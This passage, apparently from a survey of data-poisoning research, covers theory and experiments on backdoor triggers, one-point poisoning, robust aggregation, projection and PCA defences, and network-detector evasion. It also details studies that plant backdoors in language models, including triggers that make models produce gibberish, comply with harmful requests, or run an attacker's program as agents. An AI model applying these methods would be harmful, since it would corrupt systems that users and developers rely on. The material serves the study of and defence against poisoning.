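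Flynn and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in a much more general setting. Their clean data form two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix S, and the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. For squared loss with a ridge penalty α, the weight that the model places along a unit trigger direction v depends on that direction only through

g = vᵀ(αI + τS)⁻¹v,

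and it increases with g. The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the trigger. If v is an eigenvector with variance λ, then g = 1/(α + τλ), so the most damaging direction is the eigenvector with the smallest variance. The proof assumes that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the line between the class centres and remains so after any number of multiplications by S. Flynn and colleagues argue that this is normal in high dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For other losses, including the logistic loss, they prove that the weight along the trigger peaks at a finite strength, but they do not prove which direction is worst.

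They tested these predictions on the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, with about 9,600 images for training, 2,400 for testing and 3,072 features per image. They poisoned 5% of the training data by adding a 2×2-pixel patch to the top-left corner of airplane images and relabelling them as automobiles. They varied the length of the training trigger over 20 values from 0 to 1.5 and kept the length of the test trigger at 0.5. They averaged the results over 25 runs for both logistic regression and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network.

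As training strength increased, attack success peaked and then declined for both models. Logistic regression behaved almost identically on artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariances as the photographs, which suggests that those two quantities account for most of the effect in that model.

To test direction, Flynn and colleagues replaced the patch with 20 different eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, spread across the full range of variances, and set the strength of both triggers to 0.5. The attack on ResNet-18 worked best along the low-variance eigenvectors. This test is better evidence about direction than Wang and colleagues' simulation, because the strength stayed the same while the variance along the trigger changed over a wide range.

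Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger. A stronger trigger separates the poisoned images further from the rest, so the model can fit them without distorting how it handles ordinary images. In the theory, this gain disappears when examples vastly outnumber features. A defender who checks only clean accuracy is therefore less likely to notice a strong training trigger than a weak one, even when the weak one does more damage.

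### How one poisoned point can be enough

Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack could succeed with a vanishing share of poisoned data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single point can be enough, even if the attacker has not seen any of the training examples. The attacker does need to know:

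- a bound R on the length of the clean inputs;
- the number of training examples n, the training algorithm and its settings;
- the type of model and the range of its outputs, from −B to B.

For regression, the attacker also needs to query the trained model to set the strength of the test trigger precisely. For neural networks, the attacker needs a bound on how quickly the output changes near the poisoned point. The network theorem also assumes very wide layers with no constant terms, and weights that stay close to their random starting values during training.

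The argument is simplest for a linear classifier trained with hinge loss, which penalises every example whose score is below 1 on the correct side. The attacker places one point, labelled +1, in a random direction at a distance r from the origin. The trained weights are a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by a number between 0 and C. The constant C sets how much training errors count relative to the size of the weights, and every penalised example gets the full multiplier C.

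Suppose the poisoned point's score is still below 1. Its own term then contributes Cr² to that score. If no clean input has a cosine of more than τ with the poisoned direction, each of the n clean examples can subtract at most CτRr. (This τ is unrelated to the one in the formula for g.) The score is therefore at least

C(r² − nτRr).

If r is large enough to make this more than 1, the supposition leads to a contradiction, so the poisoned point must have a score of at least 1. At test time the attacker adds B times the poisoned point to an input, which raises the input's score by at least B. Since no clean score is below −B, the new score is never negative, and the classifier assigns the input to the attacker's class.

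In an unused direction, τ = 0, so the poisoned point's length r only has to exceed 1/√C. In a random direction, the term nτR dominates. For example, with 1,000 training images of 784 pixels each, about 95% of random directions have a cosine below 0.145 with every image. The formula then requires a poisoned point about 145 times as long as the bound on clean inputs, which any check on length would catch.

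Much shorter points worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues used the classification datasets Spambase (spam mail), Phishing (fraudulent websites), Covertype (forest types), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and the regression datasets Parkinsons (patients' motor impairment) and Abalone (the age of shellfish). They trained linear models on all seven and neural networks on MNIST, Covertype and CIFAR-10, and averaged over ten random splits of the data. With one poisoned point in the training set, every classifier gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input. Performance on clean inputs barely changed, apart from a modest drop in some cases. On Spambase, CIFAR-10 and Parkinsons, the poisoned point was no longer than the longest clean input. The test trigger could still be conspicuous, since on CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest clean image.

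Peinemann and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear models: poisoning along an unused direction leaves the model's predictions on all clean inputs unchanged, so no test on clean data can find the backdoor, however large the test set. They checked this by adding a feature that was zero for every clean example and putting the poisoned point along it. On 100 random test inputs, the poisoned and clean models' predictions agreed to two decimal places.

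Peinemann and colleagues show that one poisoned point can be enough to plant a backdoor. They state that they did not study whether a defender could detect the point, so their result does not establish that it would get past a filter.

### What projection would remove

These results suggest that removing the spare directions before the model can learn in them could serve as a defence. The following argument is an inference from the theorems, not an experimental result from the four papers. It assumes that the defender knows the clean subspace, but in practice the defender may have to estimate it from data that include poisoned points.

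1. Let P be the projection onto the clean subspace. A clean input x already lies there, so Px = x and the projection loses nothing.
2. If the trigger t is perpendicular to the subspace, then Pt = 0. The poisoned training example x + t becomes P(x + t) = x, an ordinary input with a false label.
3. The model cannot learn to connect the false label with the trigger, because the trigger no longer appears in the training data.
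4. At test time, the trigger vanishes from the input in the same way, so it cannot change the prediction.

These steps don't depend on the type of model, so they apply to neural networks as well as linear classifiers. For linear classifiers, the projection also removes all d − s spare directions that Manoj and Blum count. If the clean data fill a convex region of the remaining subspace, the memorization capacity falls to zero.

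If the single poisoned point of Peinemann and colleagues lies in an unused direction, it would project to the origin. It would then have no effect on a linear model without an intercept, like the point (0, 3) in the leverage example.

In the other attacks, the false labels remain. If a trigger vanished completely in the setup that Flynn and colleagues used, about one airplane in ten would look like any other airplane but have the label "automobile". Their formulas cover this case as a training trigger of strength zero. For squared loss, the false labels shrink the average weight along the line between the class centres by 10%. Clean accuracy is also lowest at zero strength. Removing the trigger would therefore replace a hidden backdoor with a small loss of accuracy that ordinary testing can measure.

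A defender who has already trained on the poisoned data could project only the test inputs. The projection would turn a triggered input back into x, which a backdoored model handles normally. This would also avoid mixing the false labels with clean examples, but the backdoor would stay in the model, and an attacker could exploit it whenever someone used the model without the projection.

In the example with 3,072 features and 50 clean dimensions, about 13% of a random trigger's length would survive. When the number of features meets Manoj and Blum's condition for random triggers, the surviving part is shorter than the margin, so it cannot move a clean input across the correct boundary. However, the false labels could shift the trained boundary closer to the data than the correct one.

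When clean data vary a little in every direction, no projection can remove the little-used directions without also removing some clean variation, which may be useful for prediction. Keeping only the high-variance directions still removes the ones that Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues identify as the most damaging. The attacker then has to use a direction in which clean data vary more. In the two-axis example, the largest weight that one poisoned point can produce is 5/√q, which it reaches at a = √q. If the best remaining direction has 100 times the clean variance, one poisoned point can produce at most a tenth of that weight, and only with a training trigger ten times as strong. But with 100 times as many poisoned points, the attacker can produce the original weight at the original trigger strength.

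## How many dimensions should be kept when some of the data are poisoned?

When clean data vary in every direction, discarding a direction loses information, but keeping it gives an attacker another way to poison the data. In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) studied this trade-off for data that vary equally in all directions. Hoang found that extra dimensions make poisoning easier even though such data have no little-used directions for an attacker to exploit.

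### Robust ways to combine gradients

Hoang considers H honest points, P poisoned points and D features. (From here on, H and P no longer mean the hat matrix and the projection.) The defender trains by gradient descent, which starts from some weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. With squared loss and current weights w, the point (x, y) contributes the gradient (w·x − y)x. Ordinary training averages these gradients and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

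A single poisoned point can control this average, as it can any other average. To contribute any vector g, the attacker submits x = g with the label y = w·g − 1, so that w·x − y = 1 and the point's gradient is g. If g cancels the sum of the honest gradients at w, the average is zero and training stops there. The attacker can do this for any w.

Hoang's theorem covers two rules that resist this attack:

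- The clipped mean shortens every gradient longer than some limit Δ to length Δ, and then takes the average.
- The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. For numbers on a line, it is the ordinary median.

If most points are honest, neither rule lets the attacker set the combined gradient to an arbitrary value. But an attacker who wants the model to end up with particular weights only has to make the combined gradient zero at those weights. Those weights are then a stationary point, meaning training stays there if it reaches them.

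### Why a poisoned point can outweigh many honest ones

The gradient from each honest data point is a multiple of that point's feature vector. With many features, that vector is almost perpendicular to the direction from the current weights to the correct ones, with a cosine of about 1/√D for D features (0.01 for 10,000). Most of each honest gradient therefore points in an irrelevant direction, and these irrelevant parts largely cancel. The attacker can make all the poisoned gradients point the same way, so Hoang estimates that a poisoned point can have about √D times as much influence as an honest one.

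Each gradient, whatever its length, pulls the geometric median towards itself with one unit of force. A gradient that coincides with the median can resist a pull of up to one unit from any direction. If all P poisoned points have zero gradient at the attacker's target weights, they hold the median at zero as long as the combined pull of the honest points is no more than P units.

With normally distributed features and noise-free labels, the average pull of an honest point in the useful direction is about 0.8/√D, where D is the number of features. With 10,000 features, a million honest points have a combined pull of about 8,000, which about 8,000 poisoned points (0.8% of the data) can offset. With only 100 features, the combined pull would be about 80,000, and the attacker would need ten times as many poisoned points.

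This attack is easy to carry out. The attacker draws features from the same distribution as the honest ones and labels each point with the value the target weights predict, so the poisoned points can't be identified from their features alone. Hoang also suggests that label-flip attacks are √D times less harmful because the attacker can't control the features. That reasoning doesn't apply to this attack, which uses ordinary features and only needs freely chosen numerical labels.

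### The theorem and its conditions

Hoang's theorem applies to linear and logistic regression, with either the geometric median or the clipped mean at any limit Δ. It assumes that:

- the honest feature vectors are independent and isotropic, meaning that their distribution looks the same in every direction;
- the attacker may choose any features and labels;
- D ≥ 1,024;
- H ≥ 6,272 D ln D;
- D ≥ 169H²/P².

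Then, for any target weights, with probability at least 1 − 2/D over the honest data, some set of P poisoned points makes the target a stationary point. The result holds however the honest points are labelled.

The 169 comes from adding two bounds. Hoang rescales every honest gradient to length 1 and proves that the average of the rescaled gradients has length at most 12/√D, so the expected sum has length at most 12H/√D. The condition on H ensures that random variation adds at most H/√D, except with probability 2/D. The total is then at most 13H/√D, which is no more than P when D ≥ 169H²/P².

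If there are 100 honest points for every poisoned one, the last condition requires D ≥ 1.69 million. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure if their training data come from the web. But at that D, the condition on H requires about 152 billion honest points, and thus about 1.5 billion poisoned ones. The conditions aren't much easier to meet for smaller models. With D = 1,024, the theorem requires 44.5 million honest points and a contamination fraction of 29%. Hoang also outlines a version for smaller H, in which the number of poisoned points must grow in proportion to √(H ln D).

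These numbers are large mostly because the bounds are cautious. In the noise-free regression above, the average pull is 0.8/√D, not 12/√D. With a million honest points and 10,000 poisoned ones, the attack on the geometric median already works at about 6,400 features. The theorem guarantees that models above its threshold of 1.69 million features are vulnerable, but models below it can be vulnerable too.

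The theorem also does not establish whether training would reach the attacker's target. In noise-free regression with the geometric median, the correct weights are also a stationary point, because every honest gradient is zero there and the honest points are in the majority. Training could therefore end at the correct weights instead.

### Experiments with fewer dimensions

Hoang's experiments on synthetic data used 5,000 honest points with independent, normally distributed features, 5,000 of them for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The correct weights were 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and the defender kept only the first d features, which had the largest weights.

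The defender used two other robust rules. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate, and the trimmed mean discards the P most extreme values of each coordinate and averages the rest. At every step, the attacker submitted gradients that pushed the weights directly away from the correct ones. Hoang averaged the results over ten random datasets.

In every case, the error first fell as d increased and then rose, until the model was worse than an untrained one. The trimmed mean did badly in linear regression with just 2 poisoned points among 5,002. The coordinate-wise median did better, but poisoning less than 1% of the data still did serious harm. The best d fell as the number of poisoned points grew.

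A simplified calculation gives the same U-shape. The squared weights add up to 9.1, which is the mean squared error of an untrained linear model. Keeping d features leaves an unavoidable error T, the sum of the squared weights of the discarded features. Suppose the attacker can shift each coordinate of the combined gradient by ε times the spread of the honest gradients. If the model's total error is E, that spread is about √E, so the squared shift over d coordinates is ε²dE. Training stops when the squared error in the retained weights equals this squared shift. Therefore

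E = T + ε²dE, or E = T/(1 − ε²d).

| Features kept | Error with no poison | Error with ε = 2% | Error with ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.7 | no limit |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 4.6 | no limit |

The best choice is about 940 features at 2% contamination and about 78 at 5%. Once d reaches 1/ε², the attacker can make the error as large as they like. For small ε, 1/ε² is about H²/P², so this is Hoang's threshold without the factor of 169. The exact numbers depend on how quickly the weights shrink and how far the attacker can shift the robust rule, so they can't be applied directly to real data. The shift also doesn't have to grow with the dimension, because for some kinds of data there are robust estimators whose error does not.

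Hoang also tested classifiers on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), each with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. The model computes d random features, each a randomly weighted sum of the pixels squashed to between 0 and 1, and then learns 10d weights to sort the images into ten classes. Hoang trained it with the trimmed mean on batches of 1,000 images. The error again fell and then rose as d increased, although at most 1% of the gradients were poisoned, and in one setting only one per batch. Here d controls how flexible the model is rather than how much of the image it receives, so the experiment tests the harm from extra parameters more than the benefit of projection.

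### How far the experiments support the theory

The attacker in these experiments submits gradients directly, which makes them stronger than an attacker who can only plant data. Hoang justifies this by pointing out that for any gradient, there is a data point that produces it. But the data point that does so depends on the current weights, so an attacker who wants a new gradient at every step has to replace the data at every step. The gradient of a fixed point (x, y) always lies along x, and it shrinks to zero as the model learns to fit the label.

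Limits on feature values further restrict the attacker. In the image experiments, every feature lies between 0 and 1, so no image can produce an arbitrary gradient. Hoang accepts that such limits prevent a single point from taking complete control, but argues that the attacker's main advantage comes from the direction of the poisoned gradients rather than their size.

The synthetic experiments also do not test the theorem directly, because they use different robust rules and far fewer points per feature. The theorem requires tens of thousands of honest points per feature, whereas the linear experiments go up to one feature per honest point. With so few points, some directions have little variance in the sample by chance. With 5,000 points and 2,500 features, the least variable direction has a sample variance of about 0.09 instead of 1, and with 5,000 features it is close to zero. Part of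 the harm at large d may therefore come from directions in which the clean sample barely varies, even though the underlying distribution has equal variance in every direction.

In the synthetic experiments, however, training settled at points where the combined gradient was very small, so the damage was not just the effect of stopping too early.

### What truncation costs

Hoang's defender knows which features matter most, but a real defender usually doesn't. PCA couldn't identify them in these data, because every direction has the same variance and the order of the components depends on chance. The first 80 features carry 55% of the signal, but 80 directions chosen at random would carry only 1.6% on average. With no poison, keeping those random directions would give an error of about 8.9 instead of 4.1, hardly better than no training.

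Real data usually have some high-variance directions, but these are not always the most useful for prediction. In the earlier dataset, for example, the twelfth component mattered most. A defender could choose directions by how well they predict the labels, but an attacker who controls some of the labels could then influence the choice.

Hoang also discusses making the honest gradients more informative. If the defender knows who supplied each example, they can average the gradients from each source, which partly cancels the irrelevant parts, and then combine the averages robustly. Hoang conjectures that with N examples per source, the dangerous number of dimensions rises N-fold, with H and P now counting sources instead of examples. There is no proof yet, and an attacker who can pose as many sources would weaken the defence.

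Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, analyse a related trade-off in which the defender limits the size of each example's contribution rather than the number of directions. They assume that clean data contain rare, very large examples that carry useful signal, so a high limit preserves more of that signal but also gives poisoned examples more influence. They find the best limit for a version of ridge regression and work out how the error grows with ε.

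The answer depends on the number of features relative to the number of examples. Suppose the chance that an example exceeds size t is t^(−q), so that a higher q means large examples are rarer, and let ε be the share of examples that are poisoned. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the extra error grows as ε^(q/(q+2)). If examples vastly outnumber features, it grows as ε^(2−2/q). For q = 3 and ε = 1%, these are 0.063 and 0.002, before multiplying by constants that may differ. In this model, too, a small share of poison does more harm when there are many features for the amount of data.

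### Do larger language models need more poison?

A linear model has one weight per feature, so Hoang's D is both the dimension of the data and the number of parameters. In a neural network, the two are separate, because an engineer can add parameters without enlarging the input images. Experiments on model size therefore show whether extra parameters make poisoning easier, but they do not test the effect of projecting the data onto fewer dimensions.

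Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard training set for each model had about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

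The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered a rise of 50 enough to show a successful attack, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. Results were similar when they halved or doubled the clean data for the two smaller models.

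The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results agree with Hoang that the share of poison an attacker needs can fall as models grow, but they don't fit Hoang's formula, in which the required number of poisoned points is proportional to H/√D. The parameters and the training data each grew about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models, so the formula gives an almost fivefold rise. Souly and colleagues found almost no increase, though they studied backdoors under ordinary training, while Hoang's formula is for complete control of a model under robust training.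 Manoj and Blum's theory of memorization capacity fits the results better, because the number of poisoned examples it requires does not depend on the number of clean ones.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of model size by training models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

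| Parameters | Success with an ordinary-looking file path as trigger | Success with a rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With the data held fixed, larger models were more vulnerable. The results also suggest that 250 documents would not be enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues, yet the rare string worked on only about a tenth of prompts in the largest model. Hu and colleagues' backdoor involves a more complicated action and has to survive several more stages of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive those stages.

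Other fine-tuning experiments found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that makes it issue hidden tool calls. A backdoor counted as working if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, but success was common from about 1,000 examples.

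Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in response to prompts from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

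They explain it with a ridge regression in which the unusual behaviour can be attributed to either the task or the trigger. For example, if the task has a feature value of 1 and the trigger a value of 0.5, training on 100 poisoned examples with label 1 and a ridge penalty of 1 gives a prediction to which the task contributes 0.79 and the trigger 0.20. If the defender then adds a very large number of clean examples of the same task, without the trigger and with label 0, the task's contribution falls almost to zero and the trigger's rises to 0.96. Clean data therefore dilute the poison but also strengthen the link the model learns between the trigger and the unusual behaviour.

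The share of poisoned data still matters for attacks that aim to lower general quality. Halder and colleagues trained language models with different amounts of randomly corrupted text and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the share of corrupted text, and both C and a were larger for bigger models. A larger C increases the damage at every ε, but a larger a makes the damage shrink faster as ε falls, so bigger models are not necessarily worse off when ε is very low.

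### Does a low-rank adapter protect the model?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a large model with fewer resources, resembles projection more closely than a change in model size does. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction BA, so a layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx. The matrix A reduces the layer's input x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The rank r is usually far smaller than the number of entries in x.

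The rank limits what fine-tuning can change, but the frozen matrix W still receives all of x. Training also adjusts A, so poisoned examples can influence which directions the correction uses. Projecting the data onto a fixed subspace avoids both problems.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Their theory assumes an infinitely wide network, in which A effectively keeps its random starting values and the correction uses only r directions of the layer's input. They argue that this restriction leaves fewer directions in which to learn a trigger, but also makes the model too simple to cope well with false labels.

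They tested this on BERT-large, an older language model, using six tasks that involved sorting text into two classes. They set LoRA's rank to 8 and ran each experiment five times. When they flipped labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as they flipped more. When they planted a backdoor, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30% on two of them. When they varied the rank from 4 to 512, lower ranks were more vulnerable to flipped labels and higher ranks to backdoors.

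The rank may not be the only cause, because Liang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so it could also affect how well a model learns a backdoor.

LoRA's advantage was smaller on a newer model with 3 billion parameters. With 2% of the data poisoned, three backdoor attacks succeeded 87% to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% after LoRA. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/99, which suggests 99 test prompts. If so, LoRA resisted each attack on only two to six more prompts than full fine-tuning did.

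*Poison with Style* (2026) also found that backdoors worked better at higher ranks. It tested ranks from 4 to 32 in an attack that makes a code-writing model produce insecure programs. But a low rank doesn't prevent backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant them in LoRA adapters, the small files of corrections that people share online. Clarke and colleagues also used LoRA to train the language models that learned to answer Michael in German.

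LoRA can also leave an existing backdoor in place. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that when a model's weights contained a backdoor before fine-tuning, several versions of LoRA did not remove enough of what the model had learned from the attacker. A defender who fine-tunes a downloaded model on clean data may therefore find that the backdoor still works.

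## Can poisoned points steer the projection itself?

In the two-axis example, PCA protects the model only if it keeps axis 1, where the squared coordinates of the hundred clean points add up to 100. If the attacker moves the poisoned point from (0, 3) to (0, 12), the sum on axis 2 becomes 1 + 144 = 145. PCA with one component then keeps axis 2 and discards axis 1, which holds everything the model needs. After projection, the poisoned point has leverage 144/145, or 0.993.

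The defence now does more harm than the attack. If the poisoned point still has the label 10, least squares on both features gives the weights 1 and 0.83, and the mean squared error on the clean points is 0.007. After PCA, the model has only the 0.83 weight on axis 2, and its error on the clean points is 1.007, slightly worse than always predicting zero.

### How far out the point has to be

With one poisoned point at (0, a), the switch happens when 1 + a² is more than 100, so a has to exceed 9.95. For the general case, let the clean data have variance λ₁ along the first component and λ₂ along some later component, which the attacker picks as a target. The attacker puts a share ε of the dataset at a distance a from the clean mean in the target direction. The variance of the whole dataset is then (1 − ε)λ₁ along the first component and (1 − ε)λ₂ + ε(1 − ε)a² along the target. The last term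 is there because the data now form two groups whose centres are a apart. Dividing everything by 1 − ε shows that the target direction becomes the leading one when

a² > (λ₁ − λ₂)/ε.

In the earlier five-point example, the variances were 8 and 2 and the poisoned point made up a fifth of the data, so its squared length had to exceed 30 to capture the first component. The point (4, −4) has a squared length of 32, just above that threshold.

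Limiting how far points can lie from the centre increases the share of the data an attacker needs for capture. If the defender of the two-axis model rejects every point more than 3 from the centre, the attacker needs about 11% of the data instead of a single point. With many features, though, the limit has to be generous, because clean points typically lie about √T from their centre, where T is the total variance. Keeping k components also makes the attack easier, because the target direction only needs more variance than the weakest of them, which has variance λₖ. A contamination fraction of λₖ/T, the share of the total variance that this component explains, is always enough. An attacker with 1% of the data can therefore displace a component that explains 1% of the variance without using any points unusually far from the centre.

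A poisoned point exactly on axis 2 has no effect on the direction of the first component until it passes the threshold, when the component switches to axis 2. Points at other angles turn the component gradually. A point at (3, 9) is only 9.5 from the origin, but it tilts the component by 32 degrees.

### Hiding a flood of traffic

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tried this kind of attack on an anomaly detector for computer networks. They used traffic records from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites. The records give the traffic volume on each of 54 links every five minutes. The detector, which Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed in 2004, fits a PCA with four components to a week of measurements. It then projects each new measurement and raises an alarm if the reconstruction residual is too long.

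The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic from one site to another. Let f be a vector with a 1 for every link on the route and a 0 for every other link. A flood of volume δ adds δf to the measurement, and the detector reacts only to the part of δf that lies outside the retained subspace. If that subspace contains 90% of the squared length of f, the residual is √0.1, or 32%, of the length of δf. The attacker can then send about three times as much traffic before the alarm goes off as they could if f lay entirely outside the subspace.

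During the training week the attacker therefore sends extra traffic, known as chaff, along the same route. Varying the amount of chaff adds variance along f, which turns the components towards f. In the simplest scheme, the attacker adds either nothing or a fixed amount at random. In a better one, the attacker watches the link where the traffic enters the network and adds chaff only when that link is busier than average, with more chaff for higher peaks. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance of its parts, so chaff that follows the peaks adds more variance than the same average volume of random chaff, which has no covariance with the existing traffic.

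Before the attack, the detector missed 4% of floods. With the better scheme, 4% more traffic on the poisoned links doubled that rate, and 10% more raised it to 24%. An attacker who fails can also try again. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) ran a fuller study the following year, *ANTIDOTE*, and saw the miss rate rise from 3.67% to 28% with the same 10% increase in traffic. They simulated a flood on each of the 144 routes in every five-minute slot of a test week, and they chose weeks on which the unpoisoned detector did best.

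To measure the worst case, they also gave an attacker unrealistic powers, including the ability to see every link and future traffic. This attacker evaded the detector 38% of the time by adding 10% more traffic, and about 90% of the time by adding 30% more. The attacker could add chaff to any link, but in a simplified version of the problem, the best strategy was to add it only to links on the target route.

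### Poisoning over several weeks

Network traffic changes over time, so an operator can't fit the PCA once on trusted data and keep it forever. Rubinstein and colleagues assumed weekly retraining, after removing any measurements the detector had flagged. In their Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector compares each week's chaff against a subspace that the previous week's chaff has rotated, so it lets most of the chaff through.

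When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. When it grew by 15% a week, the detector missed more than 70% after the same period. The detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff when weekly growth was 5% or less. At 15% it rejected more at first, but after a month the rejection rate had also fallen to about 5%.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* presents this as a trade-off between the duration of the poisoning and the volume of chaff. By the end, though, the gradual attack may need only slightly less chaff. Reaching a 50% miss rate in a single week took about 18% more traffic, while three compounding increases of 5% add up to about 16%. The attacker mainly gains by avoiding a sudden jump in traffic from one week to the next. The two figures also come from different data. Rubinstein and colleagues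 simulated the traffic for the gradual attack because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker.

Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that keeping more components did not help. The threshold derived above suggests why. Four components already capture most of the variance in Abilene's traffic, so any further ones explain little and are easy to displace. A larger retained subspace also leaves fewer discarded directions in which a flood could show up.

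The detector has weaknesses even without poisoning. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, found it difficult to tune on Abilene and on a second network, Géant, and found that routing outages could distort the retained subspace, much as chaff does. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, found that over 24 weeks of Abilene data the retained subspace consistently contained most of the two directions for traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles, so an attacker on those routes would need little or no chaff.

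### Replacing the variance with a median

PCA is easy to steer because the variance squares every distance, so one distant point can outweigh a hundred near ones. ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed in 2009, looks instead for directions with a large median absolute deviation (MAD). To calculate the MAD along a direction:

1. Project every point onto the direction and find the median of the results.
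2. Find each point's distance from that median.
3. Take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.486, which makes the MAD equal the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

If the clean data in the two-axis example are roughly normal, the MAD is about 1 on axis 1 and 0.1 on axis 2. The poisoned point supplies only one of the 101 sorted values, so it can shift a median by at most one place, whether it is at (0, 12) or (0, 12,000). It can tilt the chosen direction a little but can't switch it from axis 1 to axis 2.

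No simple formula gives the direction with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, a search method that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. It starts with one direction and tries a range of angles between that direction and each axis in turn, keeping the best and narrowing the range. It then removes the chosen direction from the data and repeats the search for the next component. It centres the data on the geometric median instead of the mean.

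ANTIDOTE also changes the alarm threshold. The original threshold formula assumes that residuals are normally distributed, but the Abilene residuals had heavier tails. With PCA-GRID, the original formula badly underestimated their spread and would have caused far too many false alarms. ANTIDOTE sets the threshold from a fitted Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. It estimates the distribution's centre and width with the median and MAD, so a few extreme residuals cannot push the threshold up.

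On clean traffic, Nelson found ANTIDOTE almost as accurate as ordinary PCA. With 10% more traffic on the poisoned links, ANTIDOTE's balance between missed floods and false alarms worsened only slightly, while PCA's worsened badly. With 20% more, PCA was close to guessing. ANTIDOTE gave better protection on nearly all of the 144 routes and rejected more of the chaff before retraining. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) also report in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that ANTIDOTE had a significantly lower false-positive rate than PCA under poisoning.

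These experiments matter because the usual guarantee for medians may not cover this attack. An attacker must alter about half of the data to move a median arbitrarily far, and random chaff added with even odds alters about half of the measurements, though each only slightly. The guarantee also rules out only unlimited damage, and an attacker can do a lot of harm by turning the subspace partway. Some other robust PCA methods provably recover the clean subspace under stated conditions.

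### Poisoning the choice of features

Many defenders reduce dimensions by keeping only some of the original features, which projects the data onto a few of the coordinate axes. An attacker can influence which axes the defender keeps. False labels can also influence the choice, because most feature selection, unlike PCA, keeps the features that best predict the labels.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three such methods (ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net) used to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones. The features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. Ridge penalises the squares of the weights, while LASSO penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops those features. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

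The attacker started with a few poisoned files and repeatedly adjusted their keyword counts. At each step, the attacker simulated the defender's training and moved the counts in the direction that most increased the model's error on clean data. Xiao and colleagues capped each count at 20, because an attacker who could add unlimited keywords would have arbitrary influence.

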